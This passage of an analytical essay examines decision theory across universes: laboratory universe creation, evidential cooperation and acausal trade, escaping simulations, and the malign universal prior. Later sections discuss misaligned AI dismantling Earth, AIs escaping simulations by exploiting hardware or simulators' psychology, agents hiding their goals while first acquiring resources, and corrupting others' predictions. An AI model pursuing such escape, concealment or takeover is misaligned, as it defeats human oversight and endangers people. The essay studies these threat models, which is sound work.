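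Physicists also dispute whether closed-off "baby" universes have an ordinary geometry. *Further Evidence Against a Semiclassical Baby Universe in AdS/CFT* (2025) discusses a puzzle in which one quantum state seems to describe two spaces, one with a baby universe and one without. The baby universe in *"Filtering" CFTs at large N* (2025) has a strongly fluctuating geometry. Both papers study a different construction from the laboratory bubble, so they don't show whether the recipe would work.

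Nobody has shown that making a universe is impossible, but there is no reliable estimate of the odds, so an agent deciding whether to try would have to work with very uncertain probabilities.

### What an agent could get out of it

The condition for a worthwhile expedition was λ(G − C) + ΔU > 0. No resources come back from a laboratory universe, so G is zero. The value the agent places on the new universe therefore has to be greater than the value of the resources it uses up:

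ΔU > λC

Linde gives several reasons why a newly created universe would be useless to its creator. Taking energy from it would violate conservation of energy. Nobody could enter it, because at first it would be microscopic and extremely dense, and later it would be out of contact. The black hole left behind would give off energy as it evaporated, but no more than the creator had put in, and an ordinary black hole would do the same.

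An agent might learn some physics by creating a universe once. Instrumental convergence gives it no other reason to create universes, so a civilisation or AI that made them in large numbers would probably value what was in them.

Three hypothetical paperclip maximisers each have 10 kg of steel, enough for 10,000 paperclips. If one of them tried to make a universe, it would use up all its steel. The attempt would succeed with probability *p*, and a new universe would contain *n* paperclips on average.

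| What the agent counts | Value of making paperclips | Value of trying to make a universe | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips anywhere | 10,000 | *p* × *n* | Tries if *p* × *n* is more than 10,000 |
| Paperclips in its own universe | 10,000 | 0 | Makes paperclips |
| Paperclips it can verify | 10,000 | 0 | Makes paperclips |

Suppose the new universe had a trillion galaxies averaging a trillion paperclips each. Then *n* is 10²⁴, and the agent that counts all paperclips should try if *p* is more than 10⁻²⁰. Guth's estimate for 10¹⁴ GeV is far below that threshold. But with Linde's estimate of one in 20,000, each attempt would be worth 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips. Even if the agent gave Linde's estimate only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, an attempt would be worth about 5 × 10¹³ paperclips.

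The agent would also need an enormous accelerator, but it could use the same one many times. Since its utility is additive, it faces the same choice with each further 10 kg of steel. It might therefore spend all its steel on new universes and never make a paperclip in its own universe. If inflation in the new universe kept producing further universes without end, as Linde thinks it might, *n* would be infinite, and the agent would face all the problems of infinite totals.

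In a 1997 book, Guth argued that laboratories could never compete with natural inflation, which may be producing new universes at an exponentially growing rate. The additive agent would still have reason to create universes, because the natural ones would exist whatever it did. But an agent with diminishing utility over everything that exists might place little value on one more universe.

Whether the agent that counts only paperclips in its own universe would also count those in a child universe depends on what "its own universe" means. McCabe points out that the child becomes separate from its parent only if we look at space at one moment. When we include the past, the two belong to a single connected spacetime. If the designers had defined a universe as everything in one connected spacetime, this agent would count the child's paperclips too.

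The agent that counts only what it can verify might not be able to tell whether an attempt to create a universe had worked. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) lists this among the open problems, because a baby universe would look like an ordinary miniature black hole. Some physicists have suggested that the two would give off radiation at different rates. A difference in radiation might show that a universe had formed, but not how many paperclips were in it. The agent would value the attempt only if it accepted inferring the number from a well-tested theory as verification.

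### Choosing what the new universe contains

An agent couldn't stock the new universe with paperclips or send a factory to make them. Guth calculates that inflation would stretch the starting region by a factor of at least 10²⁵, so anything already in it would be spread almost infinitely thin. Linde makes the same point about a message written on the young universe, which would be stretched so much that the inhabitants would live in the corner of one letter.

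The creator could perhaps choose the laws of physics, but nothing else. McCabe lists what someone would have to specify, including the number of dimensions, the forces and their strengths, the types of particles and the initial rate of expansion. To get paperclips, the agent would need laws that allow iron to form and intelligent life to evolve, and it would then have to rely on that life choosing to make paperclips.

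Linde thought a creator might be able to select a new universe's physical laws by choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields. This would work only if inflation started at a fairly low energy, because at a high enough energy the universe would split into regions that together cover every type of physics that inflation allows. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) likewise predicts that an eternally inflating baby universe would divide into regions covering all possible types of symmetry breaking, the process that helps determine which forces and particles a region has.

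An agent might be able to choose what kind of universe to make only at low energies, where it would have almost no chance of making one. Guth's estimate makes tunnelling hopeless at those energies and perhaps possible near the Planck scale, where Linde expects the new universe's contents to vary most. The two estimates come from different models, so the conflict may not be exact.

A paperclip maximiser can accept this, because a universe can't contain fewer than zero paperclips. An agent that likes paperclips and dislikes staples just as much has a harder decision. If it expects equal numbers of each, a new universe is worth nothing to it, and it would do better to keep the steel it would have used to create one. In a simulation, though, it could delete the staples.

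### Creating universes that contain suffering

People who care about happiness and suffering are in a similar position to the agent that dislikes staples. In *Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues against making universes in a laboratory. If one laboratory universe leads to infinitely many others, and each has some chance of containing suffering, there will almost certainly be infinite suffering, including endless repetitions of the Holocaust. Tomasik thinks this suffering would matter no less because nobody in our universe could see or prevent it.

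The same reasoning implies that there would also be infinite happiness, so the argument needs a further claim about how the happiness and suffering compare. Tomasik suggests several, including that creating a life of suffering may be worse than failing to create a happy one, and that causing torture may be wrong even for the sake of good things elsewhere. Someone who thinks that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering could accept all his claims about the physics and still want to create the universe.

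Eduardo Guendelman, a physicist who helped develop the theory of laboratory universes, compares their creators to parents, who have children knowing that the children's lives will include pain as well as joy. Parents can usually comfort and protect a child, but, as the science writer Zeeya Merali points out, the creators of a universe would have no control over the wellbeing of anyone in it. Nobuyuki Sakai, who proposed the monopole method, thinks society should eventually worry about the ethics but can wait because any experiment is decades away.

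Carl Shulman doubts that making a universe would change anything that matters. If infinitely many universes exist already, there is infinite suffering and happiness whatever we do. We could affect only the "measure" of universes, roughly the share of reality that each type makes up, and on some accounts a new universe wouldn't change even that. Tomasik partly agrees, because adding squares to an infinite checkerboard seems to leave it unchanged. But if there is one bubble above every whole number, and someone adds a second above every multiple of 25, it seems natural to think that there are now more bubbles. He says he could change his mind if it turned out that only the measure is real.

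In Tomasik's informal online survey of about 100 people, 37 favoured creating laboratory universes and 62 opposed it. He suspects that people who have never experienced extreme suffering would give it too little weight. He would like people who aren't focused on reducing suffering to adopt Shulman's view, since they would then have less reason to make universes full of things they value.

An agent that shared Tomasik's values would also want to stop others from creating universes. It would have no use for distant galaxies itself, but any civilisation living in one might be able to create a universe. Because the starting material might weigh only a few kilograms, the agent would have to closely monitor everyone who had the technology.

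## Cooperation with agents in universes that cannot be reached

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, can ignore the M paperclips in a universe it can't reach, as long as M is the same whatever it does. But the agent can only estimate M, and its own choice might give it reason to revise that estimate. For example, if a machine in the other universe runs almost the same program, then when the agent decides to do something, it learns that the machine has probably decided to do the same.

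If E[M | *a*] is the number of paperclips the agent expects in the other universe given that it chooses *a*, the difference in expected utility between two actions is

N(*a*) − N(*b*) + E[M | *a*] − E[M | *b*]

The last two terms cancel only if the choice between *a* and *b* provides no evidence about the other universe. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on cases where they don't cancel.

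### A letter to twenty people

Oesterheld, who originally called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, explains it with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate receive the same letter. A reply of "C" earns each of the other nineteen people $2, while a reply of "D" earns the sender $5. Each person cares only about their own money.

Whatever the others do, replying D leaves you $5 richer. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone gets $5, whereas if everyone replied C, everyone would get $38. If the other nineteen are exact copies of you, reading the same letter in identical rooms, they will all reply as you do. You will then get $38 by replying C or $5 by replying D, so C looks like the better choice.

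Real people are less alike, but the link between their choices doesn't have to be perfect. If your replying C raises the probability that each of the others replies C by *x*, you gain 38*x* dollars on average and give up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile if *x* is more than about 13%.

This reasoning treats your reply as evidence about the other replies. An agent that follows evidential decision theory always reasons this way, because it weighs each outcome by its probability given the agent's action, whether or not the action causes the outcome. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its action, so it would reply D even when playing with copies of itself.

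Your reply gives you no evidence about the others' replies if you already know them. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting replies and tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will reply D. Your own reply then gives you almost no new evidence, so you may as well take the $5. If the postal worker gives everyone similar predictions, nearly everyone takes the $5 and ends up poorer.

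Oesterheld thinks people on Earth usually know too much about one another for this kind of cooperation to matter much. Other universes suit it better, because nobody here can see what anyone there has chosen, and those universes may contain a vast number of similar agents. If your cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, the expected number who cooperate rises by ten million.

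### The same game between universes

A large enough universe probably contains many agents that make decisions in much the same way but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering, in a world where little remains. She can reduce it slightly more, gaining one unit of utility, or she can build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another universe, an art-lover lives in a world with plenty of art but also much misery, which she could easily relieve.

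If two agents think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other is helping too. Each therefore has a reason to adopt a policy of serving other cooperators' values whenever it can do much more for them than for its own. Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each in its own universe. A paperclip maximiser that joined them would treat paperclips as one good among many, and would expect agents elsewhere to make some paperclips.

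An agent can benefit from this cooperation only if it cares about more than its own thoughts and actions and its concern extends to other universes. Other cooperators must be able to work out roughly what it wants and have the power to provide it. Cooperation must also leave everyone better off than they would be without it.

An agent can receive help from agents other than the ones it helps. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three decide in the same way, then A's helping B is evidence that C is helping A. Pretending to help gains an agent nothing, because it is evidence that the others are pretending too.

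### How acausal trade differs

Acausal trade relies on prediction instead of similarity. Each agent works out what the other would do, perhaps by simulating it, and helps only if the other would help in return, as in "I will make diamonds if you make widgets for me." The two agents could have completely different designs, as long as each can predict the other accurately. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, contrast this with ECL, where an agent sets no condition and treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents are likely to do.

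A trader usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating, and it benefits from knowing the partner well. In ECL, agents don't have to verify each other's cooperation. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld compares this to playing against a copy of yourself, where you only need to know beforehand that the copy reasons as you do. Learning a lot about the other agent can even do harm, as the postal worker's news did.

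Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suspects that only superhuman AI could manage acausal trade, while people might be able to take part in ECL, but he doubts there is a sharp line between the two. Similar agents are rarely exact copies, so each must work out what a slightly different mind would decide in a slightly different situation, while that mind is trying to do the same.

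### Widgets and diamonds

Suppose universe 1 can make 10 widgets or 30 diamonds, and universe 2 can make 30 widgets or 10 diamonds. An agent that wants widgets controls universe 1, and an agent that wants diamonds controls universe 2. Both agents care about the goods made in both universes, although neither can send anything to the other.

| | Universe 2 makes diamonds | Universe 2 makes widgets |
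|---|---|---|
| Universe 1 makes widgets | 10 widgets, 10 diamonds | 40 widgets, no diamonds |
| Universe 1 makes diamonds | No widgets, 40 diamonds | 30 widgets, 30 diamonds |

If each agent makes what it wants, there are 10 widgets and 10 diamonds. If each agent specialises in what its universe makes best, there are 30 of each, so both get three times as much. But the widget-lover would do even better if both agents made widgets, because there would then be 40 widgets and no diamonds. The agents face the same dilemma as the people who received the letter.

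Let *q* be the probability that the diamond-lover specialises if the widget-lover does, and let *r* be the probability if the widget-lover doesn't. The widget-lover expects 30*q* widgets if it specialises and 10 + 30*r* if it doesn't, so it should specialise when

*q* − *r* > 1/3

If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the widget-lover expects 24 widgets from specialising and 16 from making its own. If they are only 60% likely to match, the figures are 18 and 22, so specialising isn't worthwhile.

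The widget-lover gains nothing from specialising if it counts only widgets in its own universe. It would end up with none, because all 30 widgets would be in universe 2. It should therefore make its own 10 widgets, even if it is certain that the diamond-lover will match its choice. The arrangement also fails if only the diamond-lover has such a narrow goal, because it would not value diamonds in universe 1.

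An agent could also give the other universe some weight *w* between 0 and 1. The condition becomes

*w* × (*q* − *r*) > 1/3

Even if the agents' choices always match, the widget-lover will specialise only if it values a widget in universe 2 more than a third as much as one at home.

### Filling a universe with what it makes best

*Universes can specialize*, an essay from April 2026, applies this reasoning to all the resources a civilisation could reach. Other universes might have different physical laws and might not contain atoms, so some could be far better places to make widgets than ours. The essay suggests that our descendants simulate other universes to learn what cooperators there value, and then make whatever our universe can supply best. If most agents did this correctly, "diamonds" of some kind would fill most of our universe, whatever its owners originally wanted.

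The essay assumes that utility is roughly linear, at least beyond some low threshold. This matters because an agent that wanted only ten widgets would gain nothing from having thirty.

The exchanges could involve more than two parties. A civilisation could make diamonds to earn credit with diamond-lovers, then spend it on getting widgets made elsewhere. The essay warns that the market analogy is imperfect, because cooperators might instead maximise a single combined utility function, but some economic principles would still apply. For example, suppose Alice, in another universe, would pay a great deal for someone to put a particular QR code in ours. The maker couldn't charge her that much, because competitors here would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of the work.

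Some people might not want to maximize the amount of anything. The essay describes in a note people who want one small structure in each of many universes, or who want the whole of one small universe used in a particular way. If a tenth of universes were much better than the rest for making most goods, the other nine-tenths might be used mainly for requests like these. A universe full of diamonds could also hold one small structure with almost no loss of diamonds.

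The essay quotes informal comments from experts. Anthony DiGiovanni had the impression that people who work on acausal trade already knew and accepted the main claim, at least as a baseline. Emery Cooper thought it plausible that universes with different physics should specialise a lot. But Cooper expected "porous and situational values", which the comment doesn't define, to account for a significant part of the value, though not of the resources. Cooper also expected compromise goods to be important. For example, many values concern groups of complex minds, so one society might partly satisfy several of them. The essay expresses more doubt that compromise goods would help agents with rigid goals, such as a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. A third expert hadn't fully considered the question.

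One reader of the essay couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods that can never reach them. The reply conceded that the basic argument requires caring about other universes. Another reader objected that the number of widgets other universes produce, M, is a constant, so making fewer widgets here is a pure loss. This objection assumes that M is the same whatever the agent chooses and so cancels when the options are compared. It fails if the agent's choice is evidence about M.

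### Dividing the gains

In the example, the two universes are equally productive, so it seems natural for both to specialise completely. Suppose instead that universe 2 is ten times as productive and can make 300 widgets or 100 diamonds. Complete specialisation would give the diamond-lover only 30 diamonds, when it could have made 100 by itself. It would do better to use only part of its universe for widgets. If it uses a sixth, the widget-lover gets 50 widgets instead of 10, and the diamond-lover gets about 113 diamonds instead of 100. But using a tenth or a quarter would also leave both better off, and the agents can't discuss which fraction to choose.

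Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem. In his model, each agent has a set of possible actions, a utility function and a disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no agent could do better without another doing worse. He shows that the agents can reach such an outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, as Oesterheld proposed, but choosing the weights is difficult.

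Oesterheld favours putting everyone's utility on a common scale by adjusting for how much it varies. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. Dividing each agent's total by the most it could get, which is 310 widgets or 130 diamonds, is simpler but has the same flaw in the widget example. Universe 2 then adds 300/310 to the sum by making widgets, but only 100/130 by making diamonds. It should therefore make only widgets, which leaves the diamond-lover with 30 diamonds.

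Treutlein instead suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Under this solution, the diamond-lover in the example would use a sixth of its universe for widgets. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents might settle on it without talking, just as two people who lose each other in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station.

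Agents can also gain from cooperating when neither is better at making anything. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit that either of them spends on her. Bob gets √(2*x*) when one of them spends *x* units on him, so his returns diminish separately for each spender. If each spends everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 and he gets 2 + 2 = 4.

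Real cooperators wouldn't know who else existed. Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile deal compares what an agent gains when other types of agent cooperate with what it loses when its own type does, weighting each by how common the agent thinks that type is. Suppose there are many pairs like the original widget-lover and diamond-lover, but not necessarily in equal numbers, and that a proportion *p* of all other agents are diamond-lovers. If everyone specialises, each diamond-lover adds 30 widgets and each widget-lover stops making 10. A widget-lover therefore gains when

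30*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* is more than a quarter. A diamond-lover similarly needs more than a quarter of the others to be widget-lovers.

These gains can shrink quickly as an agent becomes less confident that other types exist. When utility grows with the square root of resources, Treutlein finds that the gains are roughly proportional to the square of that confidence. They fall more slowly when utility is logarithmic.

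The model doesn't determine which deal evidential reasoners would reach. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to ordinary self-interested play can be an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about how the agents' choices depend on one another. Some agents might also do better by leaving the main deal and making their own. Much of his analysis assumes that each universe contributes separately to an agent's utility, which excludes agents that care about average happiness across the multiverse, or that value each additional widget less as the total everywhere grows.

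### Is a choice here evidence of a choice there?

Someone who accepts causal decision theory would see no reason to cooperate. The diamond-lover's choice doesn't depend causally on the widget-lover's, so the widget-lover loses 10 widgets by making diamonds and gains nothing. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and about 20% gave the evidential answer. The problem is a standard test of whether to treat your choice as evidence of what a predictor has already done.

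Nguyen and Aldred describe a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that seems to count against the causal view. You have to take one of two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 pays $9 more. But P is the proposition that the past was such that it would cause you to take Bet 2. If you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. Since you can't cause the past, causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet 1, even though you lose $1 if you take it.

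Evidential decision theory has awkward cases too. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. It would be silly for someone who enjoys smoking to give it up merely because it is a sign of the condition. Defenders reply that the condition causes a desire to smoke, so someone who already feels this desire learns nothing more about their health by acting on it.

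An agent that is unsure which decision theory is right might still cooperate. If evidential reasoning is correct, its choice could matter in an enormous number of universes, so even a small chance that it is correct could outweigh what the agent gives up in its own universe. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable using this argument to persuade someone who is almost certain that causal decision theory is right, but they think such certainty is unjustified.

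An objection remains even if one accepts evidential decision theory. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a widget-lover that specialises mainly gets evidence that other widget-lovers are making fewer widgets.

Suppose a widget-lover's choice is *c* times as much evidence about diamond-lovers as about other widget-lovers. The condition for a gain becomes

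30*pc* > 10(1 − *p*)

If half the agents are diamond-lovers, *c* has to be more than a third. Finnveden guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. At exactly 10%, a widget-lover would gain only if more than 77% of the others were diamond-lovers, and a diamond-lover only if more than 77% were widget-lovers. They can't both gain if they agree about the proportions, unless cooperation brings each of them more than ten times what it gave up for each partner, instead of three times. Universes with very different physics might allow gains that large, but nobody knows.

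There are reasons to expect *c* to be higher. Finnveden points out that the argument for cooperating is almost the same whatever someone's values are, so people with different values might respond to it in the same way. Oesterheld notes that agents with many different goals can use the same decision theory. But an agent's choice may be the strongest evidence about what the agents most similar to it will choose, and Finnveden allows that having the same values may be an important part of that similarity.

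Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents can avoid the problem by making a very general commitment to promote all the cooperators' values, since agents with different goals and options could then all face the same decision. A commenter on their article doubts that this would help. When an agent later has to make a particular sacrifice, its decision may be evidence only about others who face a similar sacrifice, not about everyone who once considered the general commitment.

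### Guessing what strangers want

An agent can't serve other cooperators' values without some idea of what those values are. Oesterheld thinks a rough idea is enough, because people often help one another without being able to describe even their own values in detail. He suggests studying how biological and cultural evolution shape what intelligent species care about.

However, a civilisation that got one detail of an alien value system wrong might make something worth almost nothing to the aliens. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom. It might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time, which most people would consider a terrible waste of a universe.

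Avoiding suffering may be a safer way to help, because more agents might agree about what is bad than about what is good. In Finnveden's example, someone thinks that ten times as many agents share their view of suffering as share their view of a good future. If those agents correlate with this person half as strongly on average, ECL would make reducing suffering five times as valuable to this person. This reasoning would help little with a paperclip maximiser, which might not care about suffering.

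A superintelligence might learn much more about other agents' values by simulating them. But if it also learned what they had chosen, its own choice would no longer be evidence about theirs. It could try to avoid this problem by choosing a policy before running the simulations and keeping to it whatever it learned. Decision theorists call this updatelessness.

### What a misaligned AI might do

Finnveden considers misaligned AIs, whose values differ greatly from those their makers intended. If such an AI had universe-wide values and accepted ECL, it might cooperate with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them. He estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to increase the chance that misaligned AIs treat alien civilisations well.

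ECL might also give people a reason to care about what misaligned AIs in other universes want. Finnveden considers this more speculative, because AIs probably have very different minds from ours and face different decisions. He would be surprised if ECL led people to give a random AI's values more than half the weight of their own, and he doesn't think it greatly reduces the importance of preventing an AI takeover.

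An AI's original goal would still matter if it joined a compromise. Oesterheld considers *m* equally powerful civilisations that each have an AI. If all the AIs maximise the same combined utility function, each civilisation's values have a weight of only 1/*m*, but they have it in all *m* civilisations. Replacing one civilisation's good values with a desire for paperclips could therefore do as much harm as it would without cooperation.

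Soares argues that an AI could cooperate in this way with other superintelligences and still take the Earth apart, without sparing the people who built it. An AI cooperates with its equals because this gets it more of what it wants, not because it is kind. Two superintelligences might each predict what the other would do, or make the same decision because they have similar designs. Humans could do neither reliably, so an AI's decision to spare them might be no evidence that it would get anything in return.

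Distant agents might give the AI a reason to spare humanity. Finnveden suggests that an AI that accepted ECL might give humanity a utopia the size of the solar system if other cooperators cared about what happened to us. Sparing the Earth would take up very little of the AI's resources, so even a weak preference among those cooperators might be enough. But they would have to value the survival of distant civilisations like ours more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. A cooperator that wanted as many happy lives as possible, for instance, might prefer the AI to use the Earth's matter for computers running simulated minds.

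## Influence over universes that simulate or predict this one

Suppose our universe is a program running on a computer in a much larger universe, and someone there watches the program and sometimes acts on what they see. An AI here could never send a probe to that universe, but it might change what happens there by arranging a cluster of stars into a message. The effect would be causal, like a computer game character's effect on the player. An agent that follows causal decision theory could therefore have a reason to pay attention to its simulators, even though it would see no reason to join in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

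Prediction could link two universes even if neither simulates the other. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai imagines a universe whose laws allow a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. No computer in our universe could do this for every program. Suppose the oracle's owner asks about a program that computes our universe and stops only if an AI makes a million paperclips. The right answer depends on what an AI here decides, although the oracle never runs the program. Dai adds that a superintelligence might be able to work out our decisions by reasoning about them, without simulating us step by step. In these cases the AI's choice doesn't cause the answer in the usual sense, so an agent that follows causal decision theory would ignore this influence.

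### Getting out of a simulation

Dai starts from Tegmark's proposal that every consistent mathematical structure exists. If that is right, computers throughout the multiverse are probably simulating our universe, some of them in universes with far more resources than ours. He suggests four ways the inhabitants of a simulation might escape.

- They could exploit a flaw in the computer's hardware or software. This might work even if nobody built the computer, because a very large universe could happen to contain a process that computes ours.
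- They could exploit a flaw in the psychology of the simulators.
- The simulators could release them out of kindness or for other moral reasons.
- The simulators could release them for their own purposes, such as having someone to talk to or play with.

Bostrom's simulation argument is about people's descendants simulating their ancestors, presumably in a universe much like this one. Dai is interested in richer universes because they could hold much more of whatever an agent values. His example is a universe that could support 3^^^3 human lives. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion 3s. A tower of only four 3s has more than three trillion digits.

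Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us that first decides whether trying to escape is wise. It then uses some of this universe's resources to search for richer universes that simulate ours or that we could influence in other ways, and works out which actions here would have the best effects there. He isn't suggesting that anyone should try to escape now.

Our descendants might never think of escaping into another universe, or they might miscalculate the value of doing so. They might not know how to value the strange things they found there, a version of the ontological crisis that de Blanc describes. They might also choose a bad way to escape. Dai sees no way for experience to correct most of these mistakes. He therefore wants AIs to improve at philosophy as they improve at everything else, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.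 A later reviewer of his essay agreed that people today shouldn't take actions aimed mainly at other universes, and should leave such negotiations to much more capable minds.

### Which goals make the search worthwhile

Suppose an agent controls 20 billion galaxies, roughly the number that light leaving Earth today could reach. It can use up one galaxy's resources to search for a richer universe. With probability *p*, the search will give it control of resources there equal to those of 10¹⁰⁰ galaxies.

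A linear agent that counts all paperclips anywhere compares one galaxy with *p* × 10¹⁰⁰ galaxies, so it searches if *p* is more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A bounded agent with utility R/(R + k), where R is the resources it controls in any universe, can get at most 1 from success. If the search costs *c* galaxies, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *c*/(R + k)

With k = 1, *p* must exceed about one in 20 billion. This agent will spend a given share of its resources only if its chance of success is at least about as large as that share. Making the richer universe bigger has almost no effect on the agent's decision.

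The two agents differ even more if the search is dangerous. Simulators who notice an escape attempt might switch the program off. The linear agent would accept a 99% risk of losing all 20 billion galaxies for a 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of success, because that chance is worth 10²⁰ galaxies on average. The bounded agent already has all but 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its maximum utility, so a one-in-ten-billion risk of shutdown would deter it, even if the search were otherwise certain to succeed.

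An agent that counts only paperclips in this universe places no value on paperclips in the richer one. It would also have no reason to care about most other universes, because nothing could come back from them. But simulators can change the world they simulate, for example by adding iron or by deleting that world. The agent guarding a cathedral would therefore have a strong instrumental interest in the people running the computer, although it might decide that avoiding their attention was safest. If the simulators could be persuaded to add any amount of iron, a linear agent that counts only paperclips in this universe might search as eagerly as one that valued the richer universe for its own sake.

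| Agent | What it could gain from the richer universe | When it would spend one galaxy on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, counts all paperclips anywhere | Paperclips there | *p* is more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Bounded, counts the resources it controls anywhere | Slightly more utility | *p* is more than about one in 20 billion |
| Counts only paperclips in this universe | Iron or protection for this universe | Only if the simulators might provide enough of either |

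If an agent that values only physical steel paperclips discovered that it lived in a simulation, everything it had made would be a pattern in a computer's memory, and the only paperclips that counted might be outside the simulation. Or the agent could decide that "paperclip" had always meant the things it had been making, in which case the discovery would change very little.

Any of these goals would be hard to identify from an agent's early behaviour. Searching for richer universes could take a lot of computing power, so an agent that cared mostly about other universes might begin by acquiring resources in this one, like any other paperclip maximiser.

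### The universal prior

Agents might also influence another universe by corrupting its inhabitants' predictions. This possibility comes from the *universal prior*, a theoretical method of prediction that weighs every program by its simplicity. A program *q* that is L(*q*) bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L(*q*)). The probability of a string of symbols *x* is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it:

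P(*x*) ∝ Σ 2^(−L(*q*)), summed over every program *q* that prints *x*

Suppose the symbols so far are 0101. A 10-bit program continues the sequence with 0, and a 20-bit program continues it with 1. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, the probability that the next symbol is 0 would be about 99.9%. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it covers infinitely many programs and some never finish. It is an ideal that real methods might approximate.

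A program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it takes to run. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu explains and extends an argument by Christiano that shows why this could matter. Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings, but it would need a long description of both. A program that simulates the whole universe from its beginning might be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler than the Earth is now. A third program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. If that universe is simple enough, the third program might be the shortest.

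Xu imagines the inhabitants working out that their physics is simple, so a program computing their universe has a lot of weight in the universal prior. They look for places where such a program would be likely to read off its output, and write accurate predictions there. When someone in another universe relies on the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants write a false prediction that leads to the result they want. For example, if someone uses the prior to choose which program to run next, the inhabitants could describe a program that contains themselves.

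People could do this too. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 each hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving the iron. That program is too complicated to have much weight, so anyone seriously trying this would look for simpler places to write.

Xu estimates that specifying a universe with intelligent inhabitants and a place to read their output takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. He thinks describing a situation in which someone was using the universal prior for an important decision would take at least a million bytes. Any program that predicts the situation well has to account for that information, so including a whole civilisation adds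 comparatively little to the program's length.

The civilisation also has an advantage over an honest program, because it doesn't have to predict well everywhere. Xu guesses that it would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those using a version of the prior that favours its own universe. If only one decision in a thousand is important, it can narrow its predictions by another factor of a thousand.

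### Why the agents would have to care about other universes

Xu describes the agents as seeking resources in other universes. He uses instrumental convergence to explain why they would gain control of their own universe, but it doesn't explain why they would want to control ours. They could never move our resources into their universe, so, like the creator of a laboratory universe, they would have to value what happened here for its own sake. Agents that counted only the paperclips in their own universe would have no reason to tamper with anyone's predictions.

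However, the argument doesn't need many agents to have universe-wide values. Xu compares it to a claim that something exists, since one simple universe with suitably motivated inhabitants could be enough. If one civilisation in a thousand had such values, a program would need only about ten extra bits to pick it out, compared with the eight million bits in a million bytes. Agents that cared about distant universes would also be the ones that interfered, so someone who used the universal prior would be exposed mainly to them, even if most agents didn't care.

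### Costs and rivals

Even agents that cared about our universe might not think influencing it was worth the computing power. They would have to simulate many other universes in enough detail to learn who was using the prior and for what, and they could instead use that computing power for things they valued at home. Xu replies that they would have to do most of this work only once and could then influence many universes. This reply is stronger for linear agents than for bounded ones, which would gain little after the first few universes.

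The agents also couldn't see which part of their universe a program was reading. In the Game of Life, the simplest place to read might be a particular cell from the first moment onwards, long before anyone had evolved to control it. Christiano answers that an honest program has a similar problem, because picking out one keyboard on one planet is complicated too. The program that simulates the agents only has to be simpler than other programs that predict equally well. The agents could also write in many likely places at once, though they would never find out whether they had succeeded.

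Another difficulty is that nobody can use the universal prior itself. People would use a faster method, which would probably favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. The agents therefore seem able to influence the universal prior but not the methods people actually use. Defenders reply that real methods rarely find the fastest program, so a clever civilisation might still predict better than its competitors. Xu concludes that a version of the prior that penalises slow programs might reduce the danger without removing it.

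If many civilisations wanted different things, their influence might also cancel out, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu points out that each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the simplest civilisation could outweigh all the others. If 100 civilisations had equal influence, each could choose to act with a probability of 1%, so that each got a hundredth of the resources on average. Linear agents should be content with this, but bounded agents would rather have a guaranteed share, which they might arrange through acausal trade.

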